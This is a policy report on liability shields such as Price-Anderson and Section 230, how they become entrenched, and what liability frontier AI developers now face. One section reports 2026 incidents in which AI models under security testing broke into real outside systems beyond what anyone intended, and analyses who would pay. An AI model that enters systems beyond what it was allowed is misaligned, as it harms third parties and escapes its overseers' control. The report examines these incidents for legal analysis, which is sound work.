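Cessna reopened its production lines in 1996, and the industry shipped 2,816 aircraft in 2000, three times as many as in 1994 but only about 16% of the 1978 figure. The experts GAO consulted, half of whom came from industry associations, rated the law the main cause of the recovery in manufacturing. They also mentioned the strong economy and a new system that let companies buy shares in a business jet.

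The earlier fall also had several possible causes: recessions, rising fuel and maintenance costs, Congress's repeal of a tax credit for business investment, and the availability of thousands of used planes. *Strict Product Liability and Safety* (Nelson and Drews 2008) nonetheless attributes a 90% fall in sales to liability costs.

Liability is unlikely to explain the whole decline. A company that stops building planes still faces claims over its old ones, and Cessna spent almost $25 million a year on lawsuits while its piston production lines were closed. Single-engine aircraft last about 28 years on average, so the 18-year limit removes only the last third or so of a new plane's exposure. It therefore did more to relieve companies of claims over old planes than to make new ones cheaper to sell. The average price of a piston aircraft rose by 25% after inflation between 1994 and 1999, partly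 because manufacturers were selling more advanced models. Shipments also fell by more than half between 2007 and 2010, during and after a deep recession, although the law had not changed.

Helland and Tabarrok's *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012) found that the probability of an accident fell by about 13.6% when aircraft reached 18 years of age and their manufacturers stopped being liable. Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013), a blog post by Tabarrok, explains that manufacturers had built these planes long before and no longer controlled them, so the study isolates how owners and pilots responded. They seem to have taken more care once they could not expect compensation from a manufacturer. This does not show that shielding manufacturers leads them to design safer planes. Liability may also have led to deaths by keeping old planes in use. Nelson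 and Drews found that high prices encouraged people to keep flying them, and that the ageing of the fleet raised the accident rate by 25% to 35%.

### When liability chills innovation

Some studies of liability and innovation outside the internet found more research or patenting where legal risk was higher. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, looked for conditions under which liability risk instead reduces innovation and found them in medical implants.

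Vitek, the leading American maker of artificial jaw joints, went bankrupt in 1990 after its implants began to break apart. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied about five cents' worth of plastic for each implant and earned only a few thousand dollars from it. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years and cost it more than $40 million. At about the same time, lawsuits over silicone breast implants frightened other suppliers. DuPont and several others stopped selling materials for any permanent implants, including heart valves and pacemakers.

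Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants so that their safety problems would not drive the result. After 1990, implant patents fell by 36% relative to the trend in other devices. Applications to market new high-risk implants also fell, by about half in the preferred estimate.

American companies cut back more than foreign ones, which sold into the same US market but had easier access to suppliers abroad. This supports the view that the loss of materials was the main cause of the decline, rather than patients' fear of implants or implant makers' fear of lawsuits. Patenting of the plastics themselves did not fall, because implants were a tiny part of the suppliers' business.

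In Galasso and Luo's model, a supplier facing a moderate legal risk raises its price, but one facing a large risk leaves the market because no buyer would pay enough to cover the expected cost. Exit is most likely when harm is hard to predict and the firms that use the material are small and likely to go bankrupt, which leaves the rich supplier as the only defendant worth suing. Westinghouse had a similar fear in 1956, that a small nuclear project could ruin the whole company.

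A narrow shield may be enough in such cases. In 1998 Congress shielded suppliers from liability if they had no part in designing or making an implant, but left implant makers liable. Implant patenting recovered four to five years later, though Galasso and Luo consider this only suggestive evidence.

Lawsuits against the company that designed the product seem to do less damage. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, studied 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020, 16 of which faced mass litigation. Those 16 introduced about 40% fewer new products in the affected categories during the litigation, which typically lasted seven years. The rate recovered soon afterwards, patenting did not fall, and other product categories were unaffected. Devices introduced after the litigation had fewer and less severe reported problems. The study covers established companies,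 however, and a start-up might not survive seven years of litigation.

### Software

American software companies grew up with very little liability for defects, although no general statute protected them. Section 230 covers material that other people supply, not faults in a company's own code. Hyperdimensional attributes the protection largely to contracts in which developers offer software "as is" and disclaim responsibility. Courts had refused to honour many such terms for physical products as strict liability expanded, but continued to enforce them for software.

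In *Mortenson v. Timberline* (2000), a building contractor submitted a bid $1.95 million too low because of a bug in its bidding software. Washington State's Supreme Court upheld a licence term that limited the contractor's recovery to the price of the software.

A contract cannot bind a bystander who never agreed to it, but court doctrine has made bystanders' claims difficult too. People harmed by faulty software usually lose money or data rather than suffer injuries, and judges are reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses. It is also hard to establish what a reasonably careful programmer would have done. Strict liability applies to products, and courts have often declined to treat information as a product. Sharkey gives the example of readers who became severely ill after relying on a guide to wild mushrooms. The Ninth Circuit rejected their product liability claim because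 the book's contents were ideas and expression.

An industry can therefore have something close to a liability shield without a statute. This protection is less certain than a statutory shield because judges can narrow it one case at a time. For example, a Florida court treated Lyft's app as a product in a lawsuit by a pedestrian whom a Lyft driver had hit. The pedestrian argued that the app was dangerous because it required drivers to look away from the road to answer its messages.

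## What makes an early liability rule hard to reverse?

Judges can revise their own liability rules case by case, as American courts did for cars between 1916 and 1968. Changing a statute takes a new majority in the legislature, so a statutory shield is hard to remove from the start. Lock-in is the stronger claim that removal gets harder as people come to rely on the rule.

Pierson (2000) argues in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* that early choices get locked in more easily in politics than in markets. A bad law has no competitors to replace it, whereas a company with a bad product loses customers to its rivals. Politicians also face the difficulties of a change now, while the benefits often arrive after they have left office. In 1981, when an adviser raised the long-term finances of Social Security, the US public pension system, Ronald Reagan's budget director,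 David Stockman, would not spend political capital on "some other guy's problem". Politicians can easily put off dealing with the compensation bill for a future reactor accident in the same way.

Legislators sometimes protect a law deliberately, for example by putting it in a constitution. Other laws last because their effects build support for them. In *Democracy's Long Game*, the sociologist Paul Starr tells DiMaggio that Social Security survived for this reason, while many other New Deal policies quickly disappeared. Congress can repeal Price-Anderson, Section 230 or the DMCA safe harbours with an ordinary statute, so if any of them is entrenched, it must be through its effects. Levinson and Sachs (2015) call this kind of entrenchment functional, as opposed to formal, and discuss how hard it is to identify.

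### Precedent

Pierson illustrates path dependence with an urn that holds one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats. If the first ball is red, the chance that the next is red rises from a half to two thirds, and a second red raises it to three quarters. Early draws therefore affect the eventual mix of colours much more than late ones.

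The Fourth Circuit's 1997 ruling in *Zeran* bound only the federal courts in its own region, but state and federal courts elsewhere adopted it, and the Supreme Court declined several times to review their decisions. *Interpreting the Ambiguities of Section 230* cites a rival reading from a 2003 opinion by Judge Frank Easterbrook of the Seventh Circuit, who raised the possibility that subsection (c)(1) merely defines terms and that only (c)(2) protects anyone. That reading never displaced *Zeran*, though it is hard to know whether courts followed *Zeran* because it came first or because they found it more persuasive.

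Courts strengthened the precedent by deferring to Congress. At the *Gonzalez* hearing in 2023, Justice Kagan suggested that narrowing the shield was "something for Congress to do, not the Court", and Justice Kavanaugh agreed. But Congress has a crowded agenda and seldom changes a rule that suits a powerful industry, so judges who wait for it may wait indefinitely. Rozenshtein considers having courts read the statute narrowly so that large companies lobby Congress for a clearer one. Courts have since moved toward narrower readings, but Congress had passed no replacement by early December 2026.

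Precedent evidently delayed change but did not prevent it. The Third Circuit departed from *Zeran* 27 years later, in *Anderson*, without a new statute.

### Law that courts never had to make

Because Section 230 let judges dismiss most claims early, they rarely had to decide what tort, contract or property law requires of a website that hosts harmful posts. Brad Carson told a Senate committee that both case law and legislation had stagnated for this reason (*Testimony of Brad R. Carson*, 2026). Rozenshtein quotes the law professor Blake Reid, who calls the backlog of undecided questions "interpretative debt". If Congress repealed the shield, courts would face all of them at once.

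Concern about disruption has influenced judges. At the *Gonzalez* hearing, Kavanaugh feared that a narrow reading of Section 230 would bring "nonstop" lawsuits and "economic dislocation". But courts can narrow a liability shield gradually. *Lemmon* let one kind of design claim proceed in 2021, and only five years later a jury reached a verdict against Meta and YouTube.

Europe's e-commerce directive never protected a host that ignored a complaint about illegal material, so European courts had been deciding such cases all along. If undeveloped case law were the main thing keeping shields in place, the directive's exemption should have been easier to remove than Section 230, but European legislators kept it.

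### Organised beneficiaries and unknown victims

Interest groups often form to defend a policy after it passes. *When Effect Becomes Cause* (Pierson, 1993) takes an example from the political scientist Theda Skocpol, in which Congress granted pensions to Civil War veterans, who then organised to demand bigger ones. Section 230 fits this pattern. Google and Facebook did not exist when Congress passed it, but by 2022 the five biggest technology companies were spending nearly $70 million a year on federal lobbying. People who will be harmed by websites in the future cannot organise against the law, because they do not yet know who they are.

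Price-Anderson is a weaker example of a liability rule creating its own supporters, because utilities and reactor makers were already lobbying before the Act passed. They also failed to keep its original terms. Later renewals required reactor owners to take over the government's share of the coverage and then accept a much higher ceiling on liability.

The DMCA is a better test of whether organised opposition matters, because its opponents, the copyright owners, were organised from the start. They got a takedown procedure in 1998, while Section 230 gave defamation victims nothing comparable. This suggests organisation matters a great deal when legislators write the rule. It mattered less afterwards in the United States, where Congress did not rewrite the safe harbours to suit copyright owners, even after the Copyright Office sided with them in 2020. In Europe, though, copyright owners won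 an exception to the hosting exemption in 2019.

India's 2010 nuclear law exposed suppliers to liability instead of protecting them, and it lasted only fifteen years. American reactor makers and the Indian government wanted more reactors, while the people who might one day have benefited from suppliers' extra caution had no comparable lobby. The repeal fits the theory's prediction that victims' protections are easier to remove than companies' shields, though a single case cannot prove it.

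Rozenshtein argues that the 2018 sex-trafficking exception, FOSTA, passed because it never threatened the largest platforms. Meta eventually supported it, and it imposed heavier burdens on small companies. This is plausible, but it makes the lobbying theory difficult to disprove, because its supporters can credit lobbyists whenever a bill fails and say the lobbyists didn't much care whenever one passes. Evidence from before a vote, such as how much companies spend opposing each bill, would be more convincing.

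### Investments that rely on the rule

Social Security is Pierson's clearest example of lock-in. Each generation of workers pays for the retirement of the one before, so a switch to private saving would make one generation pay for both its parents' pensions and its own. This double cost ruled out any major privatisation under Reagan. Britain's earnings-related scheme had not matured by the 1980s, so Margaret Thatcher's government faced a much smaller version of the problem and moved a large part of pension provision to the private sector. The comparison makes the argument persuasive because both governments favoured private provision and the one with fewer existing commitments achieved it.

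A nuclear reactor is an even firmer commitment than a pension contribution, because its owner cannot move it or use it for anything else. The owners' reliance on the early rule may have helped to preserve the liability cap, but in 1988 Congress still set much higher premiums, including for running reactors whose owners had invested under far better terms.

Online services have more to lose from a change in the law. Goldman (2019) argues that without Section 230, the First Amendment would not give them the same protection, either in how courts handle a case or in who wins it. Rozenshtein once urged the Supreme Court to be careful with rulings on which "trillions of dollars" depend, but now adds that when a court protects the platforms' investments, it also chooses to let the harm to users continue.

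The case for protecting investments made in reliance on the shield depends on what would replace it. Meta and Google already operate under Europe's weaker notice-and-takedown shield, so they could adapt to a similar rule in the United States at much lower cost than to full publisher liability. Their past investment is therefore a good argument against sudden repeal but a weaker one against notice and takedown.

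### Insurance and treaties

Other institutions may also adapt to a liability rule. Ordinary home insurance, for example, excludes nuclear accidents. If Congress repealed Price-Anderson and the owners' pool disappeared with it, a family near a damaged reactor could not claim on its home insurance. Once the operator's insurance ran out, the family would depend on the operator's remaining assets. Reformers would have to find another source of compensation before they could safely repeal the Act.

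This makes repeal harder, but the Act may not have caused the exclusion. Insurers have their own reason to avoid a hazard that could produce claims from every house in a region at once, and they had organised their nuclear pools before the Act became law.

A treaty can remove a legislature's power to change a rule. The US trade agreement with Mexico and Canada constrains Congress only weakly, because a later US statute would prevail over it, and members have kept introducing repeal bills since it came into force. EU law constrains member states much more. They could not repeal the hosting exemption and could at most add duties around it, as Germany did in 2017. EU legislators could not replace it until the Commission proposed a replacement, which it did only in 2020.

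### The four shields side by side

| | Price-Anderson Act (1957) | Section 230 (1996) | DMCA safe harbours (1998) | EU hosting exemption (2000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form of shield | Channelling and a cap, with a federal indemnity at first | Immunity | Safe harbour | Safe harbour |
| Expiry date | Ten years at first, now the end of 2065; applies only to new reactors | None | None | None, but a review every two years |
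| Conditions | Owners buy insurance and join the pool | None under (c)(1); good faith under (c)(2) | Prompt removal after notice; a policy on repeat infringers | Prompt removal once the host knows of illegal material |
| Who could change it | Congress | Congress, or courts by interpretation | Congress, or courts by interpretation | EU legislators on a Commission proposal, or the Court of Justice by interpretation |
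| Main changes | Owners' pool replaced federal indemnity for large reactors (1975–82); much higher ceiling (1988) | *Zeran* (1997); FOSTA (2018); successful design claims (from 2021) | *Viacom* on specific knowledge (2012); *Cox* on liability without the safe harbour (2026) | Copyright exception (2019); Digital Services Act (2022); *Russmedia* and *Coyote* (2025–26) |
| Status in December 2026 | In force | In force; appeals courts disagree about recommendations | In force; broadband companies need it less | In force as part of the Digital Services Act; uncertain for services that rank posts |

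### What an expiry date does

Only Price-Anderson had an expiry date, and Congress revised it more thoroughly than either internet shield. Three of the renewals changed who would pay for an accident or how much. Congress has amended Section 230 only twice. An expiry date is also stronger than the EU's review clause, because supporters need a vote to keep the law, and everyone else can ask for something in return.

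The deadlines do not fully explain the changes to the law. Congress changed the rules on fault in 1966 without a deadline, and the 1988 renewal came after the accident at Three Mile Island. The deadlines also put fairly little pressure on Congress, because a lapse affects only new reactors, and utilities had mostly stopped ordering them. Congress missed the deadline twice, in the 1980s and the 2000s.

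An expiry date for Section 230, like the one two House committee leaders proposed in 2024, would put far more at stake than Price-Anderson's does, because every service would lose its protection on the same day. That would put pressure on Congress to agree on a replacement, but Congress could just as easily renew the law unchanged at the last minute. Price-Anderson's deadline now puts much less pressure on Congress than it once did, because the latest renewal lasts until 2065, when few of the legislators who voted for it will still be in office.

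### Lock-in or continued approval?

In his work on path dependence, Pierson warns against assuming that a law survives because it is useful. Survival alone does not show that people are stuck with the law, either.

The Price-Anderson Act offers an unusually good test of whether a liability rule persists through lock-in or continued approval. Existing reactors keep their cover if the Act expires, so Congress does not have to renew it to protect past investments. Congress renewed it every time anyway, to cover reactors that had not been built. This suggests approval more than lock-in, at least among legislators. Some of that approval may reflect lobbying by an industry that the Act helped to establish, but legislators also made the industry pay more, which it would hardly have chosen if it had fully controlled the decision.

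Section 230 is harder to classify. Pierson expects that under lock-in, people stop proposing alternatives because those alternatives have become unrealistic. Members of Congress often propose alternatives to Section 230, but they disagree about what is wrong with it. As the Cato Institute notes, some critics blame the law for harmful content, while others believe platforms use it to bias online speech against a political party. People who want platforms to remove more content and people who want them to remove less might both vote for repeal, but not for the same replacement. This kind of disagreement would protect a new law as much as an old one, so it is neither lock-in nor approval.

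The timing of changes is also evidence against simple lock-in, which predicts that a rule becomes harder to change as it ages. Courts mostly widened Section 230 during its first two decades, but Congress and the courts have narrowed it since 2018. Starr observes that a law may look entrenched only until a determined opponent tests it, and plaintiffs' lawyers have tested Section 230 persistently. Patashnik and Zelizer, writing about the 2010 US health insurance and banking reforms, likewise argue that political scientists underestimate how fragile inherited policies can be.

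A bill that imposed stricter liability only on new services would help distinguish between these explanations. It would not affect existing investments, so it should attract wide support if reliance is the obstacle. If legislators approve of the present rule or cannot agree on another, the bill should fail as earlier ones have. It would be a poor law because it would burden challengers and spare Google and Meta, but a similar bill that exempted small companies could provide the same evidence.

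European legislators came closer to a fresh choice in 2022, when they could have used the Digital Services Act to replace the liability exemption adopted in 2000. One of their main reasons for keeping it was to avoid a patchwork of national rules, which had been just as good a reason in 2000. This suggests that they kept the exemption because they approved of it, since a rule is locked in only if it has become harder to replace since it was adopted. But by 2022 thousands of companies had organised their work around the exemption, and the vote doesn't show how legislators would have chosen without them.

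## What liability do frontier AI developers face now, and what changes are proposed?

No US statute gives frontier AI developers a general liability shield, so ordinary tort law applies. An injured person can sue a developer for negligence or argue that its model is a defective product. *Liability Rules and Standards*, from the US government telecommunications agency NTIA, adds that civil rights, consumer protection, labour, intellectual property and contract law already govern AI systems. The outcomes of claims against developers are still hard to predict, because the best-known American rulings come from trial courts and do not bind other judges.

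### Section 230 and a model's own output

Section 230 protects a service only from liability for information that someone else provided. A chatbot composes its own answers, so its developer probably counts as at least a co-author. In *Roommates.com*, a website lost its protection because it helped to create users' profiles. At the *Gonzalez* hearing in 2023, Justice Gorsuch suggested that a program that writes poetry or polemics does more than select and arrange other people's material. Cox and Wyden, who wrote Section 230, have also said that it does not cover generative AI.

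It is less clear whether Section 230 protects a developer when a model repeats text from a source. A model that quotes a defamatory web page word for word does much the same as a search engine that displays an excerpt, which Section 230 protects. A summary is harder to classify, because the accusation comes from the page but the wording comes from the model. A developer could also argue that a user who asks for an insulting story about a neighbour has supplied its substance. This defence fails if the model generates a false accusation of a crime in reply to a neutral question, because nobody else provided that information.

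Section 230 is even less likely to protect a developer from claims about agents, which are models that carry out tasks such as buying goods or running code. A claim that an agent deleted someone's files, for example, does not concern anything the developer published.

### The chatbot cases

Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son died by suicide in 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app for talking to fictional characters. Garcia sued Character Technologies, the app's maker, along with its founders and Google. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the federal trial court in Orlando let most of the claims proceed. Conway treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of proper age checks, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment protected the conversations,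 but Conway was not prepared to hold at that stage that a model's output is speech. The company did not rely on Section 230.

Conway also let Garcia pursue Google on the theory that it had supplied a component of the app. This matters to frontier developers because thousands of other companies build products on their models. But Character Technologies and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

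The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August in a California state court. They brought product liability and negligence claims, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's plans and that OpenAI had rushed its safety testing. OpenAI denied responsibility, saying that ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken the company's terms of use. Seven similar lawsuits followed in November 2025. Causation is likely to be the hardest issue in these cases, because the plaintiffs have to show that the chatbot contributed substantially to a decision that had other possible causes.

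In December 2025 the estate of Suzanne Adams also sued OpenAI. Her son had killed her in Connecticut, and the estate alleges that ChatGPT had reinforced his delusions about her. Adams had never used ChatGPT or accepted its terms of use, so OpenAI cannot rely on them. The case therefore tests what a developer owes to bystanders.

OpenAI won an earlier defamation case, *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), over ChatGPT output that falsely said Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. A Georgia judge ruled for the company before trial because OpenAI had warned users that ChatGPT makes mistakes, the journalist who received the output had not believed it, and Walters had not shown that OpenAI was careless or that he had lost anything.

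### The Munich ruling

On 28 May 2026 the Munich Regional Court temporarily barred Google from repeating false claims that linked two Munich publishers to subscription scams. The claims had appeared in AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's search results. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) reports that the court held Google directly liable and rejected its argument that people can check the sources themselves. Earlier German rulings that protect search engines did not help Google.

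According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*, the judges gave three reasons. The overviews are in Google's own words, they contained claims that appear in none of the sources, and victims would have no remedy if the law treated overviews like search results. Someone defamed on a web page that Google lists can sue the page's author, but if the accusation appears only in the overview, there is no other author to sue.

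Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks*, calls the falsehood ordinary but the court's theory of liability unusual. Security Management, a trade magazine, reports that the court also denied free-speech protection to algorithm-generated statements and that Google plans to appeal. The order carries fines of up to €250,000 per violation, but it is an interim injunction from a trial court and does not award damages. It also concerns a company that showed its own model's output to the public. A developer whose customer publishes the output would have a better argument that the statement is someone else's.

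### A model under test enters another company's systems

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes a similar incident that OpenAI reported in July, involving agents OpenAI was testing and the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

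Suppose a company in this position spends $400,000 on investigation and repairs and loses $1 million in sales while its website is down. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal hacking law, lets victims sue if their losses reach $5,000 within a year. Those losses include repair costs and revenue lost through an interruption of service, so the company could claim the full $1.4 million. But it would have to prove that the developer intentionally accessed its computers without authorisation.

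In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, decided on 4 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit considered who "accesses" a computer through an AI agent. Perplexity's Comet browser has an assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. Amazon withdrew permission and sued. A trial judge ordered Perplexity to stop, following a 2016 case in which Facebook revoked a company's access to its site. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that Facebook won that case even though its users had voluntarily shared their login details with the company.

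The Ninth Circuit lifted the order against Perplexity. It held that Amazon was unlikely to win because the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) describes the decision as one that could protect AI developers. EFF, which filed a brief in the case, agrees with the court that users operate the tool.

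This reasoning may not help a developer testing its own model. A test has no customer, and the developer's staff start the model and set its task, so they are in the position of Perplexity's users. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) also stresses that the court ruled on the facts presented, which did not include an agent that went somewhere nobody had sent it.

The victim would still have to prove intent. The developer would reply that its staff meant the model to attack only a simulation. The victim could argue that the staff did intend a break-in and were mistaken only about whose computer it was. That argument is stronger if the developer chose the target than if the model reached it without being directed there, and stronger still if staff noticed the intrusion and let it continue. The victim could not sue for carelessness under the CFAA instead, because the statute expressly rules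 out claims for the "negligent design or manufacture" of software.

A negligence claim would require proof of carelessness, not intent. Accidentally giving internet access to a model that can hack looks careless, and evidence of what the model did should be in the developer's own records. But courts are wary of awarding damages for purely financial losses, so the company could recover nothing for its lost sales. Its claim would be stronger if the model had corrupted the company's data and the court accepted this as property damage.

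Other claims look weaker:

- Product liability generally applies to products that a company has sold or otherwise supplied, and a model under test has not reached the market.
- Trespass to property requires intentional interference. In California, where Anthropic and OpenAI are based, the victim must also show harm to the computer system itself.
- Strict liability would apply only if a judge decided that testing a model is abnormally dangerous, like storing explosives.

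Customers whose personal data was exposed to the model could also sue the developer, but they would need to show that the exposure had harmed them. They might find it easier to sue the company that held the data for failing to protect it, and that company could then try to recover any damages it paid from the developer.

Victims in the test case may therefore be unable to recover their losses. The hacking law covers those losses but requires intent. Negligence law does not require intent, but it may not cover the losses. A similar gap arises when a released model exceeds its customer's instructions, because neither the customer nor the developer intended the intrusion.

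### The European Union

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products and expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Manufacturers also remain responsible for defects caused by updates under their control or by a failure to supply safety updates. The directive applies to products released after 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive it replaces still covers earlier products, though a substantial modification can count as a new release.

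People can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. They normally have to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link. Because this can be very hard with a complex AI system, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence and presumes a defect if the manufacturer refuses. If proof is still excessively difficult for technical reasons, a claimant may need to show only that a defect or causal link is likely.

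A developer can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict this defence. The defence could matter a great deal to AI developers, who often cannot explain why a model behaved as it did. But a court could distinguish between a danger nobody could have found and one the developer knew about but could not explain.

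The directive would not have helped the Munich publishers or the company in the test case, because only individuals can claim under it and it does not cover injury to reputation, purely financial loss or damage to property used only for business. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have filled part of this gap. It would have let victims, including companies, obtain evidence about high-risk AI systems and made it easier to link a developer's fault to a model's output. The Commission said in February 2025 that it saw no prospect of agreement, and withdrew the proposal that October. Claims based on fault therefore still depend on the law of each member state.

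### Proposals to change US law

Congress had considered many AI bills by the autumn of 2026 but passed none that settled developers' liability. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, counted 11 bills that had cleared committee by mid-September, none of which had reached the House floor. The table groups the main liability proposals by what they would do.

| Proposal | Effect on developers' liability | Supporters | Latest step |
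|---|---|---|---|
| RISE Act | Limits | Sen. Lummis (R) | Introduced June 2025 |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Limits | State Sen. Cunningham (D), OpenAI | Referred to a Senate committee, February 2026 |
| White House framework | Limits | Trump administration | Sent to Congress, March 2026 |
| Great American AI Act | Limits state AI laws | Reps. Obernolte (R) and Trahan (D) | Draft June 2026; partly reintroduced as the FRONTIER Act |
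| Senate negotiators' draft | Adds a duty of care, overrides state AI laws | Senate negotiators | Reported September 2026 |
| AI LEAD Act | Extends | Sens. Durbin (D) and Hawley (R) | Introduced September 2025 |
| Trump America AI Act | Extends | Sen. Blackburn (R) | Draft March 2026 |
| Hawley–Murphy bill | Extends | Sens. Hawley (R) and Murphy (D) | Introduced by 1 October 2026 |
| CLAIM Act | Clarifies and extends | Rep. Trahan (D) | Draft October 2026 |
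| SAFE AI Act | Extends | Reps. Beyer (D), Jacobs (D) and Maloy (R) | Draft December 2026 |

The federal bills that members have introduced will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless they pass first, but their sponsors can reintroduce them.

### Bills that would limit liability

Illinois SB 3444 is the clearest shield for frontier developers. It covers "critical harms", such as an event that kills or seriously injures at least 100 people. According to the Illinois General Assembly's *AI Model Safety* (2026), a developer would not be liable for such harms if it did not cause them intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A developer could also qualify by accepting the EU's safety requirements or reaching a suitable agreement with a federal agency. The Act would stop applying if the federal government adopted overlapping requirements.

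SB 3444 would create a generous safe harbour, because a developer that was merely careless would keep its protection after a disaster. OpenAI supported the bill in April 2026, while Anthropic opposed it.

The federal RISE Act would also offer protection in exchange for disclosure. VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025) calls it the first stand-alone bill to combine a conditional shield with a transparency mandate. The bill mainly concerns professionals such as doctors and lawyers, who would stay responsible for checking the tools they use. AIP's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* (2025) lists no co-sponsors.

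The White House framework of 20 March 2026 asks Congress to stop states from penalising developers for other people's unlawful use of their models. The law firm Proskauer compares this with Section 230, since both limit a company's liability for its users' wrongdoing. But the framework would keep general state laws against fraud and consumer harm, so it is unclear how much protection developers would get. The framework would not protect the developer in the test case, where no third party misused the model.

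Preemption can also limit liability, depending on which state laws it displaces. The Great American AI Act would have suspended some state laws for three years. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the suspension focused on laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Ordinary negligence law does not mention AI, so it would probably have survived, but a state law making AI developers strictly liable might not have.

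DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) names two more Republicans and two more Democrats who supported the draft, but the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but thought its preemption clause would make it do more harm than good. A Senate draft reported in September would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Anthropic circulated its own bill, which would also have displaced some state laws. After safety advocates criticised the leaked text, the company said it would revise it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

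Support for preemption seems to have weakened. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other groups urged senators to let states go beyond federal standards. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act now leaves stronger state laws in place, and Obernolte is not formally a sponsor.

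### Bills that would extend or clarify liability

The AI LEAD Act would create a federal product liability claim against the developers and deployers of AI systems. Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* says the bill defines AI systems as products, which would settle the question Conway faced in *Garcia* and rule out arguments for immunity under Section 230. It would override state law only where the two conflict, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. Senator Blackburn, a Republican, took a similar approach in her Trump America AI Act, proposed the same week that the Republican White House proposed nearly opposite liability rules. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) says her draft would give developers a duty to prevent foreseeable harm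 and preempt some state AI rules. The draft would also repeal Section 230.

Later proposals respond more directly to the intrusions of 2026. Hawley and Murphy introduced a bill that would make the developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

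The SAFE AI Act draft would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This would address the main weakness of the hacking claim in the test case, since the victim would no longer have to show that the developer intended the intrusion. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, call the liability rules "ambitious" and consider the bill the strongest of the three major frontier AI proposals before Congress. Rep. Sara Jacobs describes the proposal as "a floor – not a ceiling" for state protections (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Most of the bill's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law.

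States could go further without waiting for Congress. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, has written a model state bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. Victims would not have to prove negligence, a defect or a lack of human control, and would keep any existing claims. The bill would also void contracts that require customers to pay a developer's damages. By contrast, SB 3444 would shield a developer from liability for the largest disasters unless it had been at least reckless.

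## Would a nuclear-style cap and insurance pool suit AI developers?

Like the Future of Life Institute's bill, a law modelled on the Price-Anderson Act would make AI developers strictly liable for disasters, but it would also limit what they pay. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) proposes such a law for "Critical AI Occurrences", meaning events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Legislators might define these events by the amount of damage, the kind of technical failure, the type of threat (such as a biological weapon) or the target (such as a power grid).

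### Trout's proposal

The developer's liability would be strict, exclusive and limited, and insurance would be compulsory. Trout has a separate reason for each element:

- Strict liability suits developers because they can usually prevent a disaster more cheaply than anyone else, and because they expose the public to far more risk than the public exposes them to.
- Exclusive liability means that victims could sue only the developer, not the companies that use its model. This reduces litigation and saves insurers from covering the same disaster under several companies' policies, so they can offer the developer more.
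- A cap keeps insurance affordable when losses are large and uncertain. Trout doubts that a cap far above $200 billion would make developers any more careful. It would just lead them to do less.
- Compulsory insurance turns an uncertain future cost into a bill that the developer has to pay now. Trout expects the most successful developers to be those that most underestimate the danger, much as the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overvalued the prize.

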